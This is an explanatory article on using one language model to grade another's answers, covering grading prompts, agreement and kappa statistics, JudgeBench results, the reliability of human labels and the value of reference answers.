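# Using one language model to grade another: accuracy, added context and errors

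## How one language model grades another

Developers compare large language models (LLMs) on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that every model answers under the same conditions. A short program can grade multiple-choice answers by comparing letters. Free-text answers have to be read, and this is now often done by another language model, which researchers call "LLM-as-a-judge". The judge reads the tested model's answer and marks it correct or incorrect, scores it on a scale, or chooses between it and another answer.

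A judge model's verdict can depend on the grading rule that people write into its prompt. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a set of 1,000 short factual questions that Google researchers drew from an older OpenAI benchmark, SimpleQA. One question is how many UN Volunteers worked across 54 UN missions and agencies in 2019. The tested model answered 8,333, but the reference answer, which the benchmark's makers take to be right, is 8,282. A program inserted the question, the reference and the model's answer into a fixed prompt and sent it to the judge. The prompt required a number to match the reference to its last significant figure, and the judge marked the answer incorrect. The researchers then replaced that rule and added an acceptable range to the reference, 8,199 to 8,365, or about one per cent either way. Under the new rule, the judge marked the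 same answer correct.

The verdict then goes into a total. SimpleQA allows three grades (correct, incorrect and not attempted), and Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, combine the counts into one number:

F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n)

Here c, i and n are the numbers of correct, incorrect and unattempted answers. F is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in the 2025 results, had about 553 correct, 436 incorrect and 11 unattempted answers, which gives an F of 55.6 per cent. Changing one verdict from "incorrect" to "correct" adds 0.1 point.

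A rule in the grading prompt affects many items at once, while a single item hardly matters. When Haas and colleagues rewrote the numeric reference answers as ranges, Gemini's score on an intermediate set of 1,073 questions rose from 56.5 to 58.4. In the final results, GPT-5 in second place was only 0.4 points ahead of o3 in third. Changing a rule moves every model's score, so the ranking may stay the same, but scores from two versions of the prompt are not comparable.

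### Why models took over the marking

The older method was to compare strings. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) defines the usual variants. Exact match requires an identical string, quasi-exact match first strips out capitals, punctuation and articles, and F1 gives partial credit for shared words. (This F1 counts words within one answer, whereas SimpleQA's F-score counts verdicts.)

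String comparison was tolerable while question-answering systems copied short phrases out of a passage, but it failed badly once models wrote their own sentences. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) had people re-mark 12 systems' answers to 301 questions from a standard benchmark. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, scored 12.6 per cent by exact match and 71.4 per cent by human marking. Exact match rejected "Jicheng" as a former name of Beijing because the list of accepted answers did not include it. It also rejected a full sentence about Michael Jordan's return to basketball in 1995, where the reference answer was only the year.

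The size of the error also varied between systems. The system with the highest exact-match score, 53.2 per cent, fell behind a version of InstructGPT under human marking, which put InstructGPT first even though it had scored only 33.9 per cent under exact match. Adding the same correction to every exact-match score would not have changed the ranking.

Most string-matching errors are false fails, right answers marked as wrong. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) found in *Replacing Judges with Juries* that exact match penalised their company's models for writing dates in the British or Canadian order. String matching also produces some false passes, wrong answers marked as right because they happen to contain the expected words.

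Because good translations and summaries of the same text vary in wording, researchers relied on scores that measure word overlap with a reference text. BLEU, from machine translation, measures how many of the words and short word sequences in the text being graded, the candidate, also occur in the reference. ROUGE, from summarisation, mainly measures how much of the reference reappears in the candidate. If the reference is "the court upheld the ban", the candidate "the court overturned the ban" shares four of its five words but means the opposite. The candidate "judges left the prohibition in place" has the right meaning but shares only the word "the".

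*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) measured how closely ROUGE and BLEU scores follow human ratings, using a rank correlation on which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Three versions of ROUGE averaged between 0.165 and 0.205 on a standard set of news summaries. BLEU reached 0.259 on a separate set of dialogue replies.

Human graders read for meaning, but they are slow and expensive. Wei and colleagues ran eight models on 4,326 questions, so one table of results required 34,608 verdicts, and each new model would add another 4,326. Human graders also sometimes disagree. The two annotators in the study by Kamalloo and colleagues differed on 13.6 per cent of answers. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) presents the LLM judge as an attempt to combine a human reader's grasp of context with the speed of a program.

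### What goes into a judge call

A judge call is one request to the judge model. Its prompt is a template with blanks that a program fills in for each item. The examples below come from the UN Volunteers item and, for the parts that item lacks, from a prompt for grading news summaries.

| Part | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task instruction | What the judge has to do | Assign one of three grades to an answer |
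| Question | The request that the tested model received | How many UN Volunteers served in 2019? |
| Answer | The tested model's output, whole or in part | 8,333 |
| Reference answer (optional) | An answer known or assumed to be right | 8,282, with an acceptable range |
| Source material (optional) | Documents or instructions that the answer had to respect | The news article behind a summary |
| Rubric (optional) | Written criteria for each grade | A definition of coherence, on a scale of 1 to 5 |
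| Worked examples (optional) | Sample answers with their proper grades | Seven ways of not answering a question about Barack Obama's children |
| Output format | The form of the verdict | A single letter |

Gu and colleagues summarize this process as E ← P(x ⊕ C). The model P generates the evaluation E from the item x combined with its context C, which is everything in the prompt except the item being evaluated. Because the judge generates its verdict as text, the same call can return different verdicts on different runs. Haas and colleagues used this variation to find weak spots in the old SimpleQA prompt. They graded each answer ten times at a setting that increases randomness, then read the answers on which the verdicts disagreed most.

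Grading prompts vary in length and in how they define the grades. The SimpleQA Verified prompt has 1,124 words, most of them examples and special rules. The SimpleQA prompt in *Cortex* (2026), a paper on storing context in a model's parameters, has about 80 words and no examples. Both prompts use the same three grades, but *Cortex* counts an incomplete answer as incorrect. Wei and colleagues define an answer that gives only part of the reference, without contradicting it, as not attempted, although their prompt lists "Malia" as an incorrect answer when the question asks for Obama's two daughters. Two papers can therefore report SimpleQA scores that count partial answers differently.

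Examples show how to grade answers that a definition leaves unclear. Wei and colleagues illustrate their grades with a question about which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is correct. "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" is incorrect because it includes a wrong name along with the right one. Suggesting that the user look it up online doesn't count as an attempt.

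Some evaluators shorten the response before the judge sees it. In *HLE-Verified* (2026), a re-examination of a hard academic benchmark, the tested model puts its final answer in a marked box, and a separate model call copies it out before the comparison so that the surrounding reasoning adds no noise.

The output format matters because a program has to read the verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) uses templates that call for a short explanation followed by the verdict in double square brackets. In one of the paper's tests, GPT-3.5 broke that format in 2.5 per cent of cases and GPT-4 in none. The explanation gives a person something to check besides the verdict.

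### Three forms of grading

Verga and colleagues write the basic forms of grading as functions of a judge J. With the question q added to their notation, they are:

- J(q, a): the judge scores a single answer a, with no reference.
- J(q, a, r): the judge scores the answer against a reference r.
- J(q, a, b): the judge sees two answers, a and b, and picks the better one or declares a tie.

These grading formats differ in where the standard comes from. In J(q, a), the judge model relies on the prompt and its training, so it has little to go on if it does not know the answer. With a reference answer, much of the judge's task is to compare. For example, it needs to recognise that 0.5 and one half are the same number, but does not need to work out the number itself. In J(q, a, b), the judge compares two answers with each other. This suits essays and advice, for which no reference exists, but a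 preference does not show how good either answer is, and one of two bad answers can still win.

Scoring answers one at a time also takes fewer calls to the judge model than comparing them in pairs. Scoring six models on 80 questions takes 480 calls, while comparing every pair of models takes 1,200. That doubles if the evaluator shows each pair in both orders to offset position bias, a judge's tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. However, Zheng and colleagues note that single scores may miss small differences between answers and are likely to shift more than pairwise results when the judge model changes.

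The forms also combine. For mathematics questions, the same team showed the judge two answers and a reference together.

### The first systematic tests

Two papers from 2023 fixed much of the vocabulary and many of the habits. Liu and colleagues built G-Eval, which scores summaries and dialogue replies without a reference. Their prompt contains a task description and a criterion such as coherence; the model first writes its own list of evaluation steps, then reads the article and the summary and fills in a score from 1 to 5. Raw scores turned out to be coarse. Models returned whole numbers, and often a single number, such as 3, dominated. G-Eval therefore weights each possible score by the probability that the model assigns to it:

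score = Σ p(sᵢ) × sᵢ

If the probabilities are 0.2 for a score of 2, 0.5 for a 3 and 0.3 for a 4, the weighted average is 3.1. GPT-4 did not expose its probabilities at the time, so G-Eval sampled 20 verdicts per item and used their frequencies instead. On the news summaries where ROUGE's correlation with human ratings was about 0.2, G-Eval with GPT-4 reached 0.514. This was the highest correlation of any method compared, but not high enough to make G-Eval interchangeable with a human rater.

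Zheng and colleagues measured how often a model acting as judge prefers the same answer as a person. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on subjects from mathematics to role-play, and collected answers from six models. They then gathered about 3,000 votes on the answers from 58 people, mostly graduate students. GPT-4 agreed with the human votes 85 per cent of the time, while two humans agreed 81 per cent of the time.

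Those two figures popularized the use of one language model to grade another, but they leave out ties and cases where GPT-4's verdict changed when the answers swapped places, which together make up over a third of the votes. With those cases included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66 per cent of the time, and people agreed with each other 63 per cent of the time, where random choice would give 33 per cent. Agreement also depended on how far apart the two models being compared were in quality. It fell from nearly 100 per cent for a strong model against a weak one to about 70 per cent for close rivals, which are the case where a benchmark's users most want an answer. These results are now dated, since they describe GPT-4 as it was in early 2023, grading models of that period.

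At almost the same time, Kamalloo and colleagues got a less encouraging result with a four-line judge prompt containing a question, a reference answer, a candidate answer and the words "Is candidate correct?" With InstructGPT as the judge, it accepted 30 of 47 InstructGPT answers that contained unsupported claims and that people had marked wrong. GPT-4 accepted 9 of the same answers. The researchers concluded that nothing could yet replace human evaluation. The two results are compatible, because agreeing with people about which reply they prefer is weak evidence that a judge can catch false claims that are fluently written.

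### Where judges work now

The most visible use of language models as graders is in open-answer benchmarks. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, uses OpenAI's o3-mini to decide whether an answer matches the reference, allowing for equivalent forms such as decimals and fractions. *LiveNewsBench* (2026), which tests web search on recent news, reuses the SimpleQA wording, including the last-significant-figure rule that Haas and colleagues had dropped, so it would still mark the answer of 8,333 volunteers wrong.

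In safety tests, a judge reads the tested model's reply to a dangerous request and marks whether the model refused or helped. Deployed products use judges as monitors. Llama Guard models classify users' prompts and the system's replies by type of hazard, and other judges check whether a chatbot's reply follows from the documents it retrieved. In a randomised trial of AI-written medical summaries for neurosurgical outpatients, four judges scored each summary from 0 to 10. Under the protocol, any summary that scored below 7 went back for rewriting, and physicians also reviewed the summaries that patients received.

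Developers also use judges' verdicts to improve models. *FairJudge* (2026) lists among the main uses of judges both evaluation and preference-based alignment, in which a model learns from verdicts on which of two answers is better. Gu and colleagues describe systems in which the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict, and a model that fails critiques its own attempt and tries again. Liu and colleagues warned in 2023 that if a judge favours machine-written text, using its scores as the reward in training could entrench that preference.

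When a judge model passes a wrong answer during training, it rewards the model being trained for that answer. That model then becomes more likely to produce similar answers, which the same judge will pass again. On a benchmark, the same mistake affects one score, and anyone who rereads the answer can correct it.

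## Measuring whether a judge is accurate

To measure a judge's accuracy, evaluators have people mark each answer in a sample correct or incorrect, run the judge on the same answers without showing it those marks, and count how often its verdicts match them. The human marks serve as the ground truth. When the grades are pass or fail, both graders can pass an answer, both can fail it, or they can disagree. If the judge passes an answer that people failed, its verdict is a false pass, and the reverse is a false fail.

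### A worked example

Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Case Law*, checked a judge this way on questions about South Korean fire-safety rules. The questions and the National Fire Agency's official replies came from a government petition portal. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, both answered the questions and judged the answers. As the judge, it received the question, the official reply as the reference answer and the new answer, and returned a 1 if the new answer was factually correct and complete enough, or a 0 otherwise. Two of the paper's authors then graded the answers themselves, consulting the official reply and the relevant laws.

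| | People: correct | People: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% (false passes) | 62.1% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% (false fails) | 27.1% | 37.9% |
| Total | 72.0% | 28.0% | 100% |

Several measures follow from these four numbers.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 61.2 + 27.1 | 88.3% |
| Sensitivity: share of correct answers that the judge passes | 61.2 / 72.0 | 0.85 |
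| Specificity: share of incorrect answers that the judge fails | 27.1 / 28.0 | 0.97 |
| Balanced accuracy: mean of sensitivity and specificity | (0.85 + 0.97) / 2 | 0.91 |
| Leniency: share of the judge's errors that are false passes | 0.9 / 11.7 | 0.08 |

Cohen's kappa takes one more step, because two graders sometimes agree by luck. The judge passes 62.1 per cent of the answers and people pass 72.0 per cent. If the judge handed out its passes at random, both would pass 44.7 per cent of the answers (0.621 × 0.720) and both would fail 10.6 per cent (0.379 × 0.280), so they would agree on 55.3 per cent. Kappa takes the agreement above that level and divides it by the largest amount possible:

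κ = (0.883 − 0.553) / (1 − 0.553) ≈ 0.74

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A judge that passed every answer in this sample would agree with people 72 per cent of the time, but its kappa would be 0 and its balanced accuracy 0.5. The two human graders agreed with each other (kappa 0.88) more closely than the judge agreed with them.

A benchmark that relied on this judge would give GPT-4o a score of 62.1 per cent, while people put it at 72.0. The gap of 9.9 points is the false fails minus the false passes, which can't be worked out from the agreement figure alone. Suppose another judge had these error rates reversed, with 10.8 per cent false passes and 0.9 per cent false fails. Its agreement would still be 88.3 per cent, but it would give GPT-4o a score of 81.9 per cent. Its kappa would be lower, at 0.67, but kappa doesn't show the direction of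 the errors either. Specificity would show the difference, because it would drop from 0.97 to 0.61.

Two judges with similar accuracy can err in opposite directions. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compares several judges with human annotators on whether the evidence supports the claims in AI search answers. On one annotator's 102 claims, GPT-5.2 agreed with the annotator 82.4 per cent of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 80.4 per cent. But 12 of GPT-5.2's 18 errors were false fails, while 14 of Grok's 20 were false passes. GPT-5.2 would understate the share of supported claims in that sample by about 6 points, and Grok would overstate it by about 8.

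Knowing which way a judge tends to err also helps in choosing which verdicts to recheck. In the fire-safety sample, almost 99 per cent of the answers the judge passed were right, but so were 28 per cent of the answers it failed, so a person with limited time would find more errors by rereading the fails. Chae and colleagues found that the false fails occurred mostly where the official reply was short and GPT-4o's answer gave more detail. One question, for example, asked where fire detectors could be left out on an open-air vehicle ramp. The agency named one likely exemption and advised checking with the local fire station. GPT-4o listed eight exemptions from the technical standard, including that one, and the judge failed the answer although the human graders accepted it.

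Agreement depends on both the judge and the sample. If only 30 per cent of the tested model's answers had been right, the same sensitivity and specificity would have produced an agreement of 93 per cent and a kappa of 0.84, although the judge would have been no better at grading. Sensitivity and specificity vary less from one tested model to another, as long as the answers are about equally hard to grade. An evaluator who knows both can estimate the true score from the judge's score.

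### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports the largest comparison of this kind, with 21 judge models from nine providers and about 541,000 verdicts. It uses three benchmarks in which the judge sees two answers and says which is better. MT-Bench labels are the preferences of human raters, who could also declare a tie. JudgeBench pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one. RewardBench pairs an answer marked as better in its source datasets with one marked as worse.

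The team first took one verdict per item and compared it with the label. In separate runs, they repeated items three to five times to see whether a judge gave the same verdict. They also swapped the two answers in separate runs to measure position bias. They used the least random setting for the judges and, where they could, switched off or minimized the built-in reasoning of recent models. The results may therefore understate what some of these judges can do.

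| Benchmark | Items | Mean agreement | Mean gap between agreement and kappa | Range of kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 2,391 | 83% | 38.6 points | 0.38 to 0.51 |
| JudgeBench | 350 | 79% | 23.7 points | 0.27 to 0.88 |
| RewardBench | 2,981 | 91% | 10.2 points | 0.62 to 0.90 |

Kappa was below raw agreement for every judge on every benchmark. On JudgeBench and RewardBench, this mostly follows from how kappa is calculated. With two equally common labels, chance agreement is one half, so an agreement of p gives a kappa of 2p − 1. The gap between them is 1 − p, the judge's error rate. The mean error rates, 21 and 9 per cent, are close to the gaps in the table.

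Chance agreement explains only part of the gap of nearly 40 points on MT-Bench. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance, which they put at about one third because there are three possible labels. But at that level, 85 per cent agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78, and the best judge reached only 0.51. Ties probably explain the rest, because the agreement figure leaves out every item that people called a tie, while kappa seems to include them. Zheng and colleagues' 2023 results fit this reading. GPT-4's 66 per cent agreement with people, which includes ties and inconsistent verdicts, would give a kappa of 0.49 at the same chance level. The 85 per cent figure is therefore inflated partly by chance and partly by the removal of the hardest cases to call.

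The ranking of the judges changed from one benchmark to another. By kappa, Llama 3.3 70B was fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 went from seventeenth to fifth. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro was in the top three on every benchmark. Some of these changes are noise, because neighbouring judges on MT-Bench are on average less than 0.01 apart in kappa. But the benchmarks also measure different abilities, since MT-Bench tests how well a judge predicts which answer people like and JudgeBench tests how well it finds the wrong answer. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, released almost two years apart, have nearly the same kappa on MT-Bench (0.45 and 0.46), but on JudgeBench GPT-5.4 scores about twice as high (0.61 against 0.31). A judge's rank on MT-Bench should therefore count for little when choosing one to mark mathematics.

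Repeating the test does not reveal this kind of weakness. A judge that always chose the first answer would give identical verdicts on every run and, with the correct answers placed at random, would be right half the time. Qwen 3 8B came closest to this in the study. Its verdicts on MT-Bench were the most repeatable, at 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Yet across both orders it favoured one position, choosing the answer there about 69 per cent of the time. On JudgeBench it changed its verdict on 37 per cent of the pairs when the answers were swapped, and its kappa was 0.29. Evaluators often report repeatability because it needs no human labels. Repeatability is useful, since a judge that contradicts itself cannot be right both times, but it does not measure accuracy.

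### JudgeBench and its scores

A crowd worker with a few minutes can't reliably check a long proof or a program, though people can say which of two essays they prefer. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) therefore takes its labels from the answer keys and automatic tests that come with college-level exam questions, logic puzzles, competition mathematics and programming problems. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and a program marked the attempts. The researchers kept only the questions that GPT-4o got right at least once and wrong at least once, and for each they paired a right attempt with a wrong one.

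Answer-checking programs sometimes reject a right answer because of its format, which would have left pairs with two right answers in the benchmark. To prevent this, the team had GPT-4o-mini mark the attempts again and dropped any on which it disagreed with the program. The result was 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding.

Using one model for both answers keeps their style similar, so a judge has few clues apart from the content. The mistakes also tend to be convincing, since GPT-4o itself could not reliably avoid them. But the pairs are especially hard to judge for the model that wrote them. When the team built a second set from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, Claude's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3 to 44.8 per cent.

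Tan and colleagues show the judge each pair of answers in both orders. They count the judge as correct only if it picks the right answer both times, or picks it once and calls a tie the other time. GPT-4o scored 50.9 per cent with a plain prompt. A judge that tossed a coin at each showing would be right both times on only a quarter of the pairs, so they are a little harsh in describing GPT-4o's result as no better than random guessing.

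The later results use a looser rule. Norman and colleagues took one verdict per pair. In *JudgeProfile*, a study of why judges disagree, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) also showed each pair in only one order when they asked for an overall winner. Their JudgeBench scores for Kimi K3 and Qwen3.6-27B, in the table below, are based on 154 pairs.

| Judge | Results from | Scoring | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
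| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 2024 | Both orders | 50.9% |
| GPT-4o, told to write its own answer first | 2024 | Both orders | 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | Both orders | 64.3% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 2025 | Both orders | 80.9% |
| GPT-4o | 2026 | One verdict | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 2026 | One verdict | 81.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2026 | One verdict | 90.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | One verdict | 93.5% |
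| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | One verdict | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | One verdict | 96.4% |

GPT-4o was tested under both rules and scored at least ten points higher under the looser one, though the prompts also differed. The looser rule cannot explain the best judges' higher scores, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 changed their verdicts on only about 2 per cent of the JudgeBench pairs when Norman and colleagues swapped the order of the answers. Both would still have scored well above 90 per cent under the 2024 rule. Strong models nearly failed the benchmark two years earlier, and the best judges now miss only about 15 of its 350 pairs.

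Some recent judges are less accurate. The 21 judges in Cao and colleagues' study averaged 73.2 per cent, and the smallest, with 0.8 billion parameters, scored 48.1 per cent. The researchers had used a Qwen model's verdicts to screen the pairs, which may have removed some of the hard ones.

The 96 per cent score was also measured on mistakes that GPT-4o made in 2024. In the 2024 tests, a model's accuracy as a judge was close to its accuracy at solving the same questions. GPT-4o solved 54.6 per cent and judged 56.6 per cent correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6 per cent and judged 64.3 per cent correctly. Current judges can solve most of what GPT-4o got wrong. Their accuracy is likely to be lower when they grade a model as strong as themselves on questions that neither can reliably solve, which puts them closer to GPT-4o's position in 2024. Solving and judging accuracy also matched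 less closely within individual subjects. Claude solved 88 per cent of the coding problems but picked the right program in only 64 per cent of the pairs, while GPT-4o was much better at judging mathematics (75 per cent) than at solving it (59 per cent).

### How far the human labels can be trusted

Most tasks have no answer key, so people supply the labels, and a judge's measured accuracy depends on which people the evaluator asked. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) began with 37 models as judges and 534 items, which covered harmful content, leaked personal information, factual errors and other topics. One person labelled all the items, so nobody can tell how many of a judge's apparent errors a second person would have marked as correct.

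A judge's measured accuracy can vary considerably with the annotator it is compared against. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, GPT-5.2 agreed with one annotator on 82.4 per cent of claims and with another on 94.1 per cent. The annotators labelled different claims, which may account for some of the difference. Each labelled about 100, so sampling error is roughly ±7 points on the lower figure and ±5 on the higher. The paper's explanation is that GPT-5.2 applied the category "overstated" strictly to borderline claims that the first annotator accepted. More than one label may be defensible for such claims, so whether the judge counts as wrong depends partly on convention.

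Even careful labels can be hard to interpret. Chae and colleagues list one example in a table as a false pass, meaning that the judge passed the answer and people failed it. The question was when a military building with no recorded approval date needs its first fire inspection. The official reply was to ask the Ministry of National Defense, and GPT-4o suggested asking the fire authorities. But in the commentary beside the table, they call GPT-4o's answer sound and criticise the judge for rejecting it. If the commentary is right, the example is a false fail, or no error at all. False passes make up only 0.9 per cent of the sample, so a few cases like this would noticeably change the judge's measured leniency.

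Having several people label each item makes the labels more consistent. *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests how models respond to requests that breach research integrity, had three people label each of 1,000 responses and used the majority label as the ground truth. Where each judge returned a usable verdict, GPT-5.5 matched the majority label on 90.8 per cent of responses (kappa 0.857) and Claude Opus 4.7 matched it on 91.5 per cent (kappa 0.868). But Claude returned no usable verdict on 27 responses, compared with 3 for GPT-5.5. If missing verdicts count as errors, GPT-5.5's accuracy is about 90.5 per cent and Claude's is about 89.0 per cent.

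The two judges agreed with each other 96.3 per cent of the time across the whole benchmark, more often than either agreed with people in the human check, so they probably share many of their errors. Agreement from a second judge is therefore weaker evidence that the first is right than agreement from a person, even when the two judges come from different companies.

Studies sometimes report that a judge agrees with people better than people agree with one another, as Zheng and colleagues did for GPT-4. This comparison can favor the judge. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) had three annotators rate each of 198 answers from 1 to 5, then compared the judge with the average of the three ratings. The judge's correlation with that average was 0.557 for how technical an answer was and 0.423 for how helpful it was, both higher than the agreement between individual annotators. But averaging cancels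 out much of each person's inconsistency, so the average is easier to match than one person's rating. A fairer test would compare each annotator with the average of the others and check whether the judge still scored higher.

A paper can use both human graders and a judge without comparing their grades. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (2026), a meta-analysis of how researchers evaluated text-generating systems between 2020 and 2025, therefore looks separately at whether papers that use both check the judge's grades against the human ones. If the people graded one set of material and the judge another, the human grades provide no evidence of the judge's accuracy.

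## Comparing an answer with a reference answer

A judge can decide whether an answer is correct or whether it says the same thing as a reference answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, call the second task answer matching and treat it as a separate method. Without a reference, the judge has to decide whether the response R belongs to A_Q, the set of all correct answers to the question Q (R ∈ A_Q), which may mean solving the problem. With a reference answer a, it only has to decide whether R and a are equivalent as answers to Q (R ≡ a).

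Matching an answer to a reference is usually easier than verifying it from scratch, but for some tasks verifying is easier. If a question asks for any network of points and lines that contains a loop, a simple program can check for the loop, while deciding whether two large networks have the same structure takes much more work. Matching would also wrongly reject a network with a different loop. Similarly, many different computer programs can correctly solve the same task, and an evaluator can run them instead of comparing them. For summaries, *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) concludes that a reference does harm where it is only one of many acceptable outputs.

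### Grading with and without the answer

Chandak and colleagues first measured the difference on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered without seeing multiple-choice options, and a rule-based program marked its responses against the answer key to provide the ground truth. The team then measured how closely other grading methods agreed with the program, using Scott's pi, which corrects for chance agreement much as Cohen's kappa does.

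| Grading method | Reference answer in the prompt | Scott's pi |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) | Yes | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters) | Yes | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 | No | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, one option at a time | No judge | 0.43 |
| Multiple choice, all options together | No judge | 0.26 |

The tested model solved about half of the problems, so a pi of 0.97 means roughly 98.5 per cent agreement and 0.72 means about 86 per cent. The small Qwen3 model graded far better with the reference answer than a model almost 400 times its size did without it. Standard multiple choice did worse than either grader. False passes made up 85 per cent of its errors, because a model can often pick the right option without being able to produce the answer.

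The researchers then removed the options from two sets of multiple-choice exam questions with answers in words, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, and had two people grade 800 responses from four leading models on each set. The results cover only the questions that both graders thought specific enough to have a single right answer, 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond. Given the reference answer, Qwen3-4B agreed with the graders almost as closely as they agreed with each other, and larger DeepSeek and Llama models matched that level. Judges without a reference agreed less with the graders, and over 80 per cent of the errors made by DeepSeek V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini were wrong answers marked as correct.

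This design favours matching in two ways. First, the filter removed more than half of the questions, including those with several right answers. Second, the human graders worked from the reference, so where it was wrong, a judge got credit for following it and not for finding the true answer. But on MATH, the reference would have to be wrong for about one answer in eight to explain the whole gap between DeepSeek V3 with and without a reference.

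Later work found similar accuracy in ordinary use. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) used Qwen3-30B as a judge with the SimpleQA template and compared its grades with human-reviewed labels on 240 randomly chosen replies. The judge's grades matched the labels on 97.1 per cent of replies, while those of a string-matching program matched on 83.8 per cent. On another 60 replies where the judge and the program disagreed, the judge was right 86.7 per cent of the time and the program 10 per cent.

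A judge with a reference can still pass a wrong answer. In *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026), a study of chatbot memory, the tested model five times reported finding nothing relevant to a question, then gave general advice that happened to contain the reference answer. The judge passed all five answers, but the human graders disagreed. On *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian benchmark of what chatbots remember about their users, the judge DeepSeek-R1 accepted 32 wrong answers, mostly because it misread the central meaning of the answer or the reference.

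### Questions the judge cannot answer

The value of a reference depends on what the judge already knows. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had financial professionals write 160 questions with full solutions, on topics such as how a company should account for a two-year telephone lease. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people graded each of the 1,200 responses. Dropping the responses without a clear human verdict left 1,036.

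Five of the six models then served as judges. People had also graded these models' own answers, so the team could separate the questions each judge had answered correctly from the rest. The table shows Cohen's kappa between each judge's verdicts and the human verdicts when the judge graded one response at a time.

| Judge | Judge's own answer | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human reference |
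|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, all three judges were barely better than chance on questions they had answered wrongly. A human reference restored most of the agreement. Krumdick and colleagues also found that a weak judge, Qwen 2.5 7B, could grade the same responses better with human references than a strong one, GPT-4o, could without any.

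Comparing the "right" rows with the "wrong" rows is less reliable than comparing results within a row, because the two groups of questions differ in difficulty and in how many responses were correct. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examined this problem with 11 judges and 21 tasks. Its judges also graded better on questions they could answer. But most tended to mark answers as correct whatever their quality, which looks like good grading on easy questions, where most answers are right. Once the researchers controlled for whether the graded answer was correct, the correlation between answering a question correctly and grading it correctly fell below 0.3 in 25 of 33 cases. A judge's own knowledge therefore helps it less than the raw comparison suggests. This problem doesn't affect the measured benefit of a correct reference, because each row of the table compares the same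 judge on the same questions.

Judges also tend to pass wrong answers outside English and outside exams. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026) tested judges in three languages and found that they gave too much credit to incorrect answers when they had no reference. Adding a reference changed as many as 85 per cent of the verdicts in some settings, and the changes generally agreed with a sample of human grades. Kranti and Vajjala recommend grading a sample with references before relying on a judge without them, which would show how generous the judge is on that task. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judge models and found that their scores bunch near the top when they rate responses on a scale.

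### The quality of the reference

Reference answers can be wrong. Krumdick and colleagues reviewed the GPT-4 answers that MT-Bench supplies as references for its 40 mathematics and reasoning questions, and found 15 with a wrong result or invalid reasoning. They rewrote those 15 answers before running their tests.

They also measured how much such errors matter by giving the five judges different references for questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. Average kappa was 0.69 with human references and 0.61 with GPT-4o answers that people had checked, but the difference was within the margin of error. This suggests that having people check a model's answers can replace much of the work of writing references from scratch. Average kappa was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with references that people had deliberately made wrong, which led the judges to mark many correct responses wrong. The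 low score with wrong references is partly expected, since a judge that follows a wrong reference exactly must disagree with the truth, but an evaluator still ends up with wrong grades.

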